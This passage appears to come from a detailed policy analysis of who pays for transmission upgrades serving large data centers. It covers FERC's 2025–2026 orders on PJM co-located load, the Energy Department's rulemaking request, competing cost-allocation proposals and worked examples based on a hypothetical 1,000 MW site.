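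Chairman Laura Swett and Commissioner David LaCerte defended this approach in a joint statement. They wrote that harm to third parties, especially the customers who ultimately pay, can defeat the presumption, and that FERC could still act if evidence of such harm appeared. They also rejected a strict reading of the "higher of" policy, which in their view does not require a transmission owner to choose the higher of the two rates.

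The practical case for accepting Aligned's contract is stronger than the legal one. Rejecting it would not have assigned the upgrade costs to Aligned. ComEd could still have served the campus under its state-approved retail tariff and sought rolled-in pricing for the upgrades, but without a guaranteed minimum. Chang herself called the commitments "better than not having the Agreement". FERC also confirmed that the Illinois Commerce Commission could still add consumer protections to the terms of retail service.

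Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that FERC should have held formal hearings first. It warned that a utility's costs can change dramatically during a contract, leaving households to cover any gap between the negotiated payments and the actual cost. A hearing could have produced the upgrade estimates that Chang found missing, but it would also have delayed the guarantees.

The presumption of fair bargaining is also open to question. The utility and the data center company that sign these contracts can both benefit from spreading upgrade costs over other customers, who take no part in the negotiation. ComEd's fact sheet also describes the ten-year commitment as "a condition of service". ComEd had asked the Illinois Commerce Commission to require such agreements before the utility provides retail service. Chang pointed out that if the state agreed, future contracts might not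 qualify for the presumption because they would no longer be purely voluntary. She wanted FERC to develop common standards for protecting customers, and in June 2026 FERC proposed a standard cost recovery agreement.

### Data centers beside power plants

A guarantee based on expected grid use is less helpful when a data center plans to use the grid very little. Co-located load, meaning a power user connected on the generator's side of its grid connection, can take most of its electricity directly from the generator. JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud* recounts that in November 2024 a divided FERC rejected contract changes for an arrangement its chairman at the time called "first of its kind." Under it, Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania would have supplied up to 480 MW to a data center.

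FERC then opened a broader case on PJM's rules in February 2025 and decided much of it on December 18. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it did not set clear terms for co-located load and had no service suited to customers who could limit their use of the grid. This finding was final, unlike FERC's preliminary findings of June 2026 about large loads in general, and PJM had to change its tariff.

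The case affects who pays because transmission charges are based on peak demand. PJM had let suppliers subtract the output of generators on a customer's own site from the demand they paid for. A supplier could therefore pay no transmission charge for a 1,000 MW data center whose own generator produced 1,000 MW at the peak. FERC found that this shifted costs to other customers and ordered PJM to limit it. In June 2026, FERC accepted a limit of 50 MW at any one location, with exceptions for existing contracts and for certain factories whose demand stops when their generator does.

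A plant owner that wants to serve a co-located data center must now name an eligible customer to buy transmission service for the data center. Otherwise, the owner must disconnect the plant from PJM's grid and serve the data center in isolation, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025). The eligible customer can choose ordinary network service or one of the new services, whose prices FERC partly settled in its rehearing order of June 18, 2026.

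Ordinary network service covers the data center's whole demand, including what the neighboring plant normally supplies. PJM bases its charges on that gross demand, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. **Interim non-firm service** is for customers who want network service but are waiting for upgrades. PJM can cut it off when the grid lacks room, and it becomes ordinary network service once the upgrades are complete. Its charges include PJM's administrative costs, services that keep the grid stable, and any redispatch costs, which arise when PJM runs different power plants to relieve a congested line.

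**Firm contract demand** lets a customer reserve a fixed number of megawatts from the grid and get the rest from the neighboring power plant. A 1,000 MW data center might reserve 200 MW. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) based the price on the zone's network rate because PJM must plan the grid to deliver firm contract demand and network service with similar certainty. Each megawatt costs the same as under network service, so the customer saves by reserving fewer.

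**Non-firm contract demand** lets a customer draw power from time to time when firm customers do not need the capacity. PJM's transmission owners wanted the option to charge as much for this service as for firm service. They argued that PJM would adjust the output of power plants before cutting these customers off, and that nobody yet knew whether the service would reduce the need for upgrades. Vistra, a power plant owner, objected that customers would pay a firm price for an inferior service. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which buys transmission service for its members, replied that bills would differ even at equal rates, because a non-firm customer pays only for the periods it reserves.

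FERC agreed with the generators on price, holding that non-firm service should generally cost less than firm service, partly to encourage use of spare capacity, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The transmission owners must propose a lower maximum rate or discounts open to all.

Customers of either contract demand service also pay for regulation, which corrects small imbalances between supply and demand, and for black start, which restarts the grid after a blackout. PJM bases those two charges on the data center's gross demand, so a customer cannot avoid them by reserving less. Customers must install equipment that keeps withdrawals within the agreed limit, and the penalty rate for exceeding a reservation is twice the firm rate. A customer with firm service cannot switch to non-firm service for five years.

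The new services may also change who pays for upgrades. PJM must study requests for firm contract demand in the same batches as new requests for network service, whose upgrade costs are subject to direct assignment. If PJM applies the same cost rule to firm contract demand, a co-located data center's supplier could pay for upgrades directly, unlike a supplier that adds an ordinary data center through local planning.

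### The cost of relying on a grid without using it

PJM proposed that customers reserve enough service to cover a data center's entire demand. FERC rejected this because the new services were meant to recognize that some data centers can do without the grid for part of their power. Customers can even reserve 0 MW and stay connected. That left open whether such a customer should pay toward lines it seldom or never draws power from.

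A group of transmission owners, including Exelon, American Electric Power and Dominion, proposed a Grid Reliance Charge on the difference between a data center's full demand and the service reserved for it. The initial rate would be 25.8 percent of the network rate, before an adjustment for different ways of measuring demand. The owners chose that percentage to represent the depreciation, operation and maintenance costs of keeping the grid reliable.

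In the hypothetical zone, where the rate is $100,000 per MW, the proposal would have these approximate effects on a 1,000 MW data center beside its own power plant. The figures leave out the adjustment and the charges for regulation, black start and other support services.

| Service reserved | Yearly transmission charge ($M) | Proposed Grid Reliance Charge ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| Network service for all 1,000 MW | 100.0 | 0 |
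| Firm contract demand of 200 MW | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 0 MW | 0 | 25.8 |

The transmission owners argued that a connected data center benefits from the grid even when it draws no power, because the grid steadies the site's frequency and voltage and helps its equipment ride through faults. They added that regulation and black start service would be worthless without wires to deliver them. The owners said they knew of no co-located data center that had chosen to disconnect from the grid, and concluded that such data centers should share the basic costs of operating and maintaining it. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative warned that a customer reserving nothing would be a free rider on a system that others maintain. The cooperative considered the proposed charge modest because the charge excluded the owners' profit and the related income taxes, and because the revenue would reduce other customers'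 bills.

Generators disagreed about whether any charge was justified, but all disputed the amount. Vistra argued that being synchronized with the grid is not a service in itself. Regulation and black start make up only 0.5 percent of PJM's monthly billings, and Vistra proposed using that figure to measure how much such a customer uses the grid. In the example with nothing reserved, this would cut the charge from $25.8 million to $0.5 million. Geronimo Power, a developer, objected that other customers pay no separate fee for the delivery of these support services.

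Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, accepted that some payment could be fair. It proposed charging for a "minimum system", the smallest set of equipment that would connect every customer. It objected that the owners had included depreciation on lines built to meet peak demand, although a customer reserving nothing does not add to the peak. The owners answered that utilities use the minimum system method for local distribution, not for high-voltage transmission.

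Neither side had a convincing number. No data center was willing to disconnect, which is good evidence that the connection has value, but not that it is worth a quarter of the network rate. Vistra's figure measures what PJM bills for two services, which is weak evidence of the cost of the wires that carry them.

FERC declined to impose the charge "at this time". It found that the transmission owners had listed benefits without explaining in enough detail what the services were, what they cost or how they helped co-located data centers. FERC acknowledged that the new services could raise new questions of cost causation, especially if many customers reserved little or nothing. Transmission owners can propose a charge again, and anyone can file a complaint.

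Chang had warned in December that some data centers might pay almost nothing toward the grid. In June she accepted the decision to wait because, according to her statement published by FERC, any cost shift would depend on how customers used the services. PJM must publish an annual report on the services' use and revenue, which should reveal the problem if it develops. That evidence could take years to arrive because PJM had proposed to start the new services on June 1, 2029, though FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

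### New services in the Southwest Power Pool

In January 2026, FERC accepted the High Impact Large Load (HILL) process proposed by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States. The process is meant to support a decision within 90 days on connecting a large customer. A related process speeds up the connection of power plants paired with such customers. In June, FERC approved SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service (CHILLS), which Orrick describes as non-firm service for up to seven years while the upgrades needed for firm service are built. CHILLS resembles PJM's interim service, but it is also open to data centers that are not beside a power plant. Customers can start sooner under CHILLS, but the upgrades are still needed, and CHILLS does not settle who pays for them.

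FERC cited SPP's rules and the PJM co-location case as foundations for its broader action on June 18, 2026. It limited its new PJM order to large loads that are not co-located with generation, because co-location in PJM already had its own case. Rolled-in pricing remains the usual rule for the data centers covered by the new order.

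## The dispute over the Energy Department's proposal, October 2025 to June 2026

While FERC was deciding individual contracts, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it for a national rule. On October 23, 2025, he sent the agency an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC describes as an early step for gathering comments before it decides whether to propose specific changes. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026.

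The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) lists fourteen principles for connecting new users of more than 20 MW directly to the transmission grid. One principle would make these users "responsible for 100% of the network upgrades that they are assigned" through interconnection studies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked for comment on whether they should get the money back through credits and, if so, over how many years.

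A data center would pay the full cost of its upgrades if it received no credits, but full credits would turn its payment into a loan to the utility, and the cost would end up in the shared transmission rate.

Under a separate principle, the utility serving a large load would pay for transmission service based on the most power the site may draw from the grid. Unless credits offset one of the charges, someone would pay both the upgrade costs and the standard transmission rate, a combination that FERC's 1994 pricing policy generally forbids. Wright's proposal did not mention the conflict, and much of the argument over the next eight months was about how to resolve it.

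Wright also wanted grid planners to study large loads together with power plants where feasible. In PJM, that would take most data centers out of local planning and treat them more like power plants, which pay for their own upgrades. However, data centers would pay only for the upgrades "assigned" to them, and a study of one site might never assign it the regional lines that PJM plans for many data centers at once, such as those in Maryland's complaint.

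### Federal and state authority

Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically regulated how electricity users connect to the grid. He argued that it could, because a user that connects directly to the interstate grid does so to get transmission service, which FERC regulates. FERC had reasoned similarly in 2003, when it standardized connections for large power plants. The proposal left retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states.

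NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, wanted FERC to state plainly in any final rule that it was not claiming authority over sales to end users. It also warned FERC against overriding state decisions on retail service. In a spring 2026 filing, NARUC added that separate federal rules for data centers could raise costs for other large users or lead to discrimination. To show what states were already doing, it cited a March 2026 filing by the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities.

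Some consumer advocates also defended the states' role. The Pennsylvania and Delaware advocates, filing as the Joint Consumer Advocates, asked for "cooperative federalism" that would preserve existing state jurisdiction. The Illinois attorney general joined them in December 2025.

The states' best argument is that a federal charge on a utility protects no household until a state passes the charge on to the data center. But no state can do that for data centers in other states, and the Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued in its complaint that retail remedies could not fix PJM's regional cost allocation. Meyer and colleagues cite the heads of the Virginia and Maine commissions, among others, as saying that state regulators have difficulty seeing which transmission costs large loads have caused.

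Meyer and colleagues suggest that FERC could use its existing power over utilities' records to require transmission owners to identify those costs. This requirement would not change anyone's rates, and they expect it to draw less litigation than a new pricing rule.

### The utilities' case for the shared rate

Transmission owners largely defended rolled-in pricing. Exelon did so in its first comments, in November 2025, and later commissioned a study that made a consumer protection case against direct assignment. WIRES, the transmission trade group, filed Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026) with FERC in March.

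The study includes an example of a 200 MW customer that pays only for its upgrades. Concentric extended the example to 20 GW of new large loads in PJM and calculated that they would shift $33 billion to $47 billion in costs onto other customers over 30 years, in present value. A typical household would pay about $23 to $33 more a year.

The size of the shift depends on how fast the standard rate grows. Concentric assumed growth of about 5 percent a year, below PJM's recent average of about 7 percent. If a data center paid for its upgrades during construction instead of over time, then by about its seventh year of operation it would have paid less in total than a customer on the standard rate.

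That is a good argument against charging for upgrades alone, which hardly anyone was proposing. Wright's principles included a charge for transmission service. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative noted in April 2026 that FERC had recently rejected an agreement filed by Duke Energy Carolinas, partly because for the first five years it charged a customer only for upgrades. FERC found that this shifted costs to the utility's captive customers. Concentric cautioned that it had not examined other approaches, so its study does not show that rolled-in pricing is better than charging for both upgrades and transmission service.

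Concentric also set aside the risk that a data center might never arrive or use less power than planned, noting that contracts like Exelon's transmission security agreements could address it. Travis Kavulla of NRG Energy, a power company, disagreed. He objected that the cost of upgrading the grid "bears no direct relationship" to the standard rate on which the contracts' guarantees depend, according to Energy Central's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?* Commissioner Chang had made the same objection. NRG Energy supported Wright's 100 percent principle and wanted FERC to drop the 20 MW threshold.

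Another argument for the shared rate is that upgrades help everyone. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington said high-voltage lines benefit both nearby utilities and the wider regional grid. Meyer and colleagues warn that if one customer pays for such a line, the others benefit without paying. The advocates for Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey replied in the Joint Consumer Advocates' *Supplemental Comments* (2026) that a data center may use up all the capacity its upgrade creates. They compared the result to a taxpayer-funded interstate highway whose only exit leads to one company's parking lot.

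The highway comparison suits a switchyard built for a single campus but is less convincing for a long 500 kV line, which will carry power for other customers regardless of why it was built. The advocates partly accepted this distinction. They asked for a new pricing rule for local projects first, and said that regional lines needed further legal and analytical work.

### Lines built before the demand arrives

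Consumer groups and public power utilities were more worried about timing. In November 2025, the Joint Consumer Advocates focused on large loads that arrived without enough new power plants to serve them, which could leave households paying more for less reliable service. By June 2026, the advocates were also describing how the transmission rate works while a data center is still growing. A utility may have to build at the outset for a 1,000 MW site that will not reach that demand for five years.

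In the hypothetical zone, rolled-in pricing of the $120 million-a-year upgrade costs existing customers $18 million a year if the site draws its full 1,000 MW from the first day. If the site draws only 200 MW in its first year, the rate rises to about $112,200 per MW and the upgrade costs them almost $98 million that year. The cheaper upgrade, at $60 million a year, would cost them $39 million in that first year but save them money once the site drew its full 1,000 MW.

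A guarantee like ComEd's does not close this early gap. The minimum payment follows the data center's own schedule for increasing its demand, so a customer that grows as planned owes nothing extra.

The Transmission Access Policy Study Group (TAPS), which represents utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, stressed the "enormous stranded cost risks" of lines built for customers who then leave. According to the Joint Consumer Advocates' summary, TAPS wanted each large load to pay for its upgrades in advance and earn the money back through credits if it used enough transmission service over time to cover the cost. If FERC kept relying on private contracts, TAPS wanted the parties to identify the effect on other customers before they could claim the legal presumption that a negotiated contract is reasonable.

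### The data center companies and the White House pledge

The data center industry's main economic argument is that steady customers make better use of the existing network. *Large loads and data centers*, by the energy consultancy E3, puts typical data center utilization at 80 to 90 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for residential customers. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, funded a longer E3 study, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), and reviewed it before publication. E3 states that the conclusions are its own.

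High utilization spreads fixed costs over more units of energy but has little effect on the wholesale transmission rate, because suppliers pay that rate on peak demand. A data center running all year and a factory running only at the peak hour would owe the same amount per megawatt.

A memo published by CloudHQ, a data center company, credits large customers with helping Georgia's regulators freeze Georgia Power's base rates for several years, but concedes that rates may rise when the new costs are large compared with the system's average or come before the demand does. Consumer advocates describe the same two conditions, so the remaining disagreement is about how often they occur and who should bear the risk.

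The industry may care more about speed than price. NASUCA (2025), the national association of state consumer advocates, quotes an industry filing that called timely access to power the biggest obstacle to deploying advanced computing in the United States. A rule based on each site's upgrade costs requires studies that take time, so it is unattractive even to a company willing to pay those costs.

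Meyer and colleagues warn that a court could find it unlawfully discriminatory to impose special charges on suppliers just because they serve large loads. They add that the largest technology companies could manage heavy financial guarantees more easily than smaller developers. The advocates respond that the size, number and urgency of the new data centers amount to "special circumstances", which FERC's policy already recognizes as grounds for an exception to rolled-in pricing.

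On March 4, 2026, the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Kershaw and colleagues say the president, governors and "the largest technology companies in the world" signed it. The pledge covers electricity and the infrastructure needed to deliver it. The Joint Consumer Advocates quote a passage in which companies promise to pay for all new delivery upgrades their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs" to keep the expense from reaching "the ordinary household".

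In the pledge, "adequate" need not mean "all," and it is unclear whether a company may take credits or whether paying the standard rate is enough. Under rolled-in pricing, a company could argue that it had kept its promise if other customers' rates fell. The Joint Consumer Advocates read the pledge more strictly and argued that credits would not satisfy it.

The pledge also does not change any rates by itself. Meyer and colleagues expect state tariffs to remain the main way to make such promises enforceable, through minimum bills, security and contracts with each customer. Later in March, the White House asked Congress to reinforce the approach in legislation.

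The advocates nevertheless used the pledge in a legal argument. In the 2009 *Illinois Commerce Commission* case, the court justified charging customers who benefit from a line by saying that the builder might need their money. The advocates argued that this reasoning does not apply to households when technology companies have promised to pay. This argument is stronger than the pledge's loose wording might suggest, but it depends on the companies actually paying.

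### Ways to charge for both

Charging a data center only for upgrades, or only the shared rate, can leave other customers with some of its costs, so most 2026 proposals combined the two charges. They differed over how much the data center should pay in total and how to avoid violating FERC's ban on double charging.

The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative presented credits as one option that existing policy already allows. Outside the grid operators' regions, power plants pay for upgrades first and then receive credits against their transmission charges. Under FERC's default rule, the utility repays any remaining balance after 20 years. Under TAPS's version, a data center would receive the full amount only if it used enough transmission service, so one that left early could get back less than under FERC's default rule.

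Suppose the upgrades that add $120 million a year to the hypothetical zone's costs cost $900 million to build. The data center would pay the $900 million up front. Its supplier would owe roughly $90 million to $100 million a year in transmission charges, so full credits would repay the data center in nine or ten years, ignoring interest. After that, everyone would pay what they pay under rolled-in pricing. Credits therefore protect other customers if the data center leaves early, but if it stays, those customers still pay $18 million a year more than before it came.

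Meyer and colleagues note that full credits could also leave the supplier paying nothing toward the existing network while the credits last. One remedy is to limit them. Microsoft had paid connection costs in advance to Pacific Gas and Electric, and in January 2026 California's utility commission capped Microsoft's yearly refunds at 75 percent of the utility's net revenue from the company. A similar cap on the hypothetical data center's credits would stretch repayment to twelve or thirteen years.

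**Separate charges for separate services.** The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative also suggested that the data center pay for the upgrades in return for a defined right to draw power, and pay the standard rate for using the network. FERC accepted this reasoning for power plants in PJM in 2003. Alternatively, FERC could declare that the ban never applied to large loads. It could then rule that any rate recovering less than the cost of the upgrades plus the standard rate is unreasonable. Creating connection rights would require FERC to regulate the connection, which state regulators were asking it not to do.

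**Pricing by available capacity.** Another of the initiative's options would split a data center's demand into the part the existing grid can serve and the part that needs upgrades. The supplier would pay the standard rate for the first part and the higher of the standard rate or the cost of expansion for the second. FERC approved contracts of this kind in 2014 for a wind farm whose owner wanted to use NorthWestern's lines. The option rewards companies for choosing sites with spare capacity, and the initiative argued that publishing the rates would show the public what it costs to serve large loads. This method would also require the detailed studies that make incremental pricing slow.

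Meyer and colleagues evaluated twelve options without choosing one. Besides credits and security requirements, they considered making the "higher of" policy mandatory, so that transmission owners could no longer choose the lower rate. They also considered charging the standard rate plus part of the upgrade cost, such as 25 percent. Another option was to charge a data center the incremental rate until the standard rate became higher, then switch it to the standard rate. This would answer Concentric's objection that upgrade payments eventually fall below the standard rate. They thought the most durable approach would combine strong state tariffs with more transparency and limited federal reforms.

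FirstEnergy, whose utilities serve parts of Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and West Virginia, broke with the other transmission owners on June 5, 2026, by proposing an expansion rate. Howland (2026) reported in *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* that the plan came from the gas pipeline industry. Since 1999, FERC's default has been that the customers who need a new pipeline expansion pay for it. A pipeline company may spread the cost over all customers only if it shows that existing customers will not subsidize the expansion.

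FirstEnergy proposed that the data center, its local utility and the transmission owner sign a contract of at least 15 years. The data center would pay its share of the existing transmission rate and a separate expansion rate for its own upgrades. The transmission owner would recover the full construction cost within the contract term, instead of over about 40 years, and earn the same rate of return as on its other lines. The data center would post collateral equal to the amount still unpaid. Once it had paid in full, the equipment would become part of the shared system. If other customers connected to the same equipment before then, the owner could divide the expansion charge among them each year.

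Repaying a $900 million upgrade over a 15-year contract would leave $300 million unpaid after ten years, with collateral to cover it. Ordinary depreciation over 40 years would leave $675 million in the shared rate at that point.

The advocates for Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey endorsed the plan for local projects, siding with a transmission owner and against TAPS's credits. They argued that the plan would not charge twice for anything, because the expansion rate would cover only the new equipment and the standard rate only the old. This argument is central to the legal dispute because FERC has traditionally regarded transmission as a single service over the entire grid, and on that view new and old lines are not separate things to pay for. FirstEnergy and TAPS both replied that FERC could change its policy. FirstEnergy noted that FERC, not the courts, had imposed the ban. TAPS cited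 a court ruling that an agency may change its policy if the new one is lawful and the agency has good reasons for it and believes it is better.

Maven Solutions, another commenter, called the plan a way for FirstEnergy to maximize the investment on which it earns a return. According to Utility Dive, FirstEnergy's chief executive, Brian Tierney, had told investors that large loads should pay for their network improvements but that "the utility should be earning on their invested capital". The profit motive does not make the plan worse for households as long as the data center pays the whole expansion charge, but it could encourage a utility to build more than necessary for a customer that cares mainly about speed.

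FirstEnergy's own cost estimate suggests that its existing customers might not need so much protection. Its finance chief estimated that each gigawatt of data centers would require about $250 million of transmission spending, Utility Dive reported. That is $250,000 per MW, less than a quarter of the figure in Concentric's model. At the hypothetical zone's transmission rate, upgrades that cheap would lower other customers' bills even under rolled-in pricing, once the data centers were running at full size.

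### What each proposal would charge

The table applies the proposals to the hypothetical 1,000 MW data center at full demand, with figures in millions of dollars a year. Existing customers paid $800 million before it arrived. The figures assume that the cheaper upgrade costs $450 million to build. Those for pricing by available capacity also assume that the grid can already serve half of the site.

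| Proposal | $120M upgrade: data center side | $120M upgrade: other customers | $60M upgrade: data center side | $60M upgrade: other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits, after full repayment | 102.2 | 817.8 | 95.6 | 764.4 |
| Mandatory "higher of" rate | 120.0 | 800.0 | 95.6 | 764.4 |
| Standard rate plus 25% of upgrade cost | 128.9 | 791.1 | 108.9 | 751.1 |
| Pricing by available capacity | 167.1 | 752.9 | 107.1 | 752.9 |
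| Standard rate plus full upgrade cost | 208.9 | 711.1 | 148.9 | 711.1 |
| FirstEnergy's plan, first year | 246.4 | 711.1 | 167.6 | 711.1 |

FirstEnergy's plan would charge the most at first because repayment is faster. Its expansion charge would decline each year as the data center paid down the cost, and end with the contract.

Existing customers pay less than before in every row except two, both with the expensive upgrade: the one with credits and the one with the "higher of" rate, which leaves their payments unchanged. In this example, the standard rate plus one-sixth of the expensive upgrade's cost would keep their payments at $800 million, so protecting them does not require charging the data center for everything. Any higher charge would reduce their payments. Consumer advocates regard that gain as a fair contribution to the network, while FERC has in the past treated it as a subsidy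 from new customers to existing ones. The one-sixth figure applies only if the data center reaches full demand and stays, so a smaller charge would require stronger guarantees.

### FERC promises a decision

FERC did not meet Wright's deadline. On April 16, 2026, two weeks before the deadline, FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) announced that the agency would act by the end of June. FERC had already received more than 3,500 pages of comments. As Holland & Knight's *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June* (2026) noted, the order adopted no new rules, so Wright's 100 percent principle remained a proposal.

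FERC promised a "quick, efficient, and legally durable" response. According to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), FERC planned to turn the issues Wright had raised into standards for processing large-load requests, and it told utilities they could still file their own proposals. FirstEnergy submitted its pipeline plan seven weeks later. The three state advocates filed their endorsement on June 15, three days before FERC issued its orders.

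## What the June 2026 orders say about upgrade costs

On June 18, 2026, FERC's five commissioners voted unanimously for six parallel orders, one for each grid operator. They proposed two measures that would work alongside the shared transmission rate. A public database would list the local upgrades large loads need and their costs, and a standard cost recovery agreement would guarantee a minimum payment toward transmission costs. The commissioners did not adopt Energy Secretary Wright's principle that large loads should pay for 100 percent of their upgrades, and they did not choose among the pricing plans from FirstEnergy, TAPS and others.

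The database would help state regulators see the costs but would not change who pays them. The agreement could shift a great deal of money, depending on how grid operators calculate the minimum payment, and FERC's wording allows more than one calculation.

### Preliminary findings and their legal effect

Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can replace a grid operator's rules only after finding the existing ones unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. In June, FERC made only a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff "appears to be unjust and unreasonable". It gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or explain what changes would solve the problems. They could also ask FERC to pause the case for up to 90 days while they prepared proposals. FERC's one-page summary of the orders, *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough*, lists preventing cost shifts as a benefit,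 but no tariff changed on June 18.

FERC strongly encouraged the grid operators to file their own proposals under section 205 of the same act. Section 205 has an easier legal test, because FERC must accept a just and reasonable proposal even if another would protect customers better. A grid operator could therefore win approval for a weaker cost recovery agreement than FERC might have written itself. In a statement that FERC published with the order, Commissioner David LaCerte counted this "relatively capacious standard" among the advantages of filing first. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16.

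Chairman Laura Swett said FERC had not written the national rule Wright had asked for because regions divide costs and responsibilities differently and a rule would take years to put into effect. She pointed to FERC's most recent rule on connecting power plants, which began with an advance notice in July 2021. Grid operators and utilities were still working to comply with it in June 2026. The six regions contain nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand subject to FERC-regulated rates, and Swett left open the possibility of a later rule for the rest of the country.

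Energy analysts told Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) that the orders also protected FERC, for the time being, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. LaCerte warned that FERC's restraint might not last, writing that he was ready to play "jurisdictional hardball" if the grid operators' answers were inadequate.

Commissioner Judy Chang noted as a drawback that commissioners in a section 206 case cannot discuss the issues informally with the parties or, here, with their state colleagues. FERC must therefore rely on what people file, and Chang urged everyone with an interest in upgrade costs to submit detailed evidence.

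The cost provisions are similar across the regions. According to the law firm Baker Botts, MISO, CAISO, ISO New England and NYISO must each address a lack of cost transparency and the absence of a standard cost recovery agreement. Van Ness Feldman, another law firm, reports that FERC made its preliminary finding about cost shifts for every grid operator. The details below come from the PJM order.

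### A database of local upgrades

PJM already publishes a list of transmission projects with their cost, status, equipment and main purpose. But the purpose may be listed as "load growth", which does not distinguish a data center from a new suburb, so Jacobs had to identify data center connections project by project.

FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff should require this information to be posted in one place on PJM's website, where users can search and filter it. PJM and the transmission owners would publish the total demand that large loads propose to add, for the whole region and for each zone. For each service request, they would list the upgrades needed, such as a new substation or high-voltage line, and their estimated costs. They would have to update the data regularly. Developers may want to keep some plans confidential, so FERC asked PJM to look for ways to protect sensitive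 details without losing transparency.

State regulators are the main audience for the proposed data. At a February 2026 meeting of federal and state regulators, the chair of Iowa's utility commission said that if states can't see what is driving a transmission cost, "we can't assign the cost to the causer". Commissioner David Rosner said consumers should know "who that upgrade was built for and what it cost". FERC asked state officials whether the data would be detailed enough, and Commissioner Lindsay See repeated the question in her statement.

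The database may not give state commissions all the information they need, because it would contain estimates of construction costs, while retail rates recover yearly costs. For the hypothetical data center, it might list a $900 million upgrade. A state commission would still have to work out that the upgrade adds $120 million a year to the zone's revenue requirement, and how much of that reaches the suppliers it regulates.

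A larger gap is that the database would cover only upgrades from local planning. FERC reasons that regional planning already has stricter requirements, including a search for more efficient or cheaper projects. Those requirements help PJM choose good projects but do not require it to identify who made them necessary. The database would therefore include local connections like those Jacobs counted but leave out the much more expensive regional projects in Maryland's complaint.

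### How the cost recovery agreement would work

Three parties would sign the agreement: PJM, the transmission owner and the eligible customer. Because the eligible customer is usually the data center's utility or supplier, the data center company itself would normally make no commitments in the agreement. Under the California order, by contrast, the large load itself would sign as the customer, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Into CAISO’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026).

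A supplier that signs takes on the risk of owing the minimum payment even if the data center never opens. A state-approved contract with the data center could cover that payment. Without one, the supplier would probably ask its state commission to let it charge its remaining customers. If the same utility owns the lines and serves the data center, it would be promising to pay into its own revenue requirement, so only the retail contract would provide real protection.

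The agreement would add more protection in a zone with several suppliers. Many states already make large customers pay a minimum bill, but that money goes to the customer's own supplier. If a data center never opens, the minimum bill may protect that supplier's other retail customers, while the other suppliers' customers still help pay for the unused upgrade. Buckeye Power, the Ohio cooperatives' supplier, made this point in comments that FERC cited. A wholesale agreement would apply the payment to the shared revenue requirement, so customers of all the suppliers would benefit.

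The Kansas Corporation Commission described a similar weakness in its own retail plan, which requires large customers to make minimum payments toward transmission. It told FERC that the plan cannot protect Kansans when a grid operator builds regional lines for large loads that never appear. FERC's agreement may not fully solve that problem. It guarantees a contribution to only one owner's revenue requirement, but grid operators spread the cost of many regional lines over several zones.

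**Minimum contribution.** FERC would base the guaranteed minimum contribution on the megawatts of transmission service that the supplier requests for the data center. The supplier would have to pay this amount if it took less service than expected because the data center was smaller than planned or never built. FERC did not specify a percentage of the requested service or a number of years.

**Financial security.** The supplier would have to provide collateral or other credit support "sufficient to secure" what it might owe. If it guaranteed the hypothetical data center's full transmission charge for ten years, its obligation would total about $1 billion. FERC asked for advice on how much security to require. It would let the supplier count collateral the data center had already posted under a retail agreement, so nobody has to secure the same debt twice.

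**Credits to other customers.** The transmission owner would subtract any guaranteed payments from its revenue requirement. Otherwise, the owner could collect the upgrade's cost twice, from the supplier and through the shared rate. FERC also suggested that owners include a separate worksheet in their annual rate filings to show how they credited the money.

FERC treated contracts signed directly by data centers, such as Amazon's with PECO, as useful but optional. Utilities that sign them must file them with FERC because the payments affect transmission rates. FERC asked whether such a contract could replace the supplier's agreement if it protected other customers at least as well. Commissioner See was open to letting a data center's contract satisfy the supplier's security requirement. Either change would reduce duplication, and a contract signed by the data center also binds the company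 whose plans create the risk.

### What a shortfall would cost other customers

The agreement is meant to prevent the kind of cost shift to existing customers that can occur in the hypothetical zone. With the $120 million upgrade, rolled-in pricing costs existing customers about $18 million a year more if the full 1,000 MW arrives. If only 500 MW arrives, the transmission owner spreads $920 million over 8,500 MW. The rate rises to about $108,200 per MW, and existing customers pay about $66 million more than before the project. If none arrives, the rate is $115,000 per MW and existing customers pay the whole $120 million.

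With a guarantee, the calculation is simpler. The owner must collect R + U, the old revenue requirement plus the yearly cost of the upgrades. If the data center's side pays a total of G through ordinary charges and guaranteed payments, and the owner credits all of it, then

other customers' payment = R + U − G

With a guarantee of the average rate on the full 1,000 MW, G is about $102 million. Other customers then pay about $18 million more than before the project, regardless of how much of the data center's planned load materializes. With a guarantee of the full upgrade cost, G is $120 million and other customers pay no more than before.

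The table shows the change in other customers' yearly payments, in millions of dollars, compared with the $800 million they paid before. The figures include the cheaper upgrade, which adds $60 million a year.

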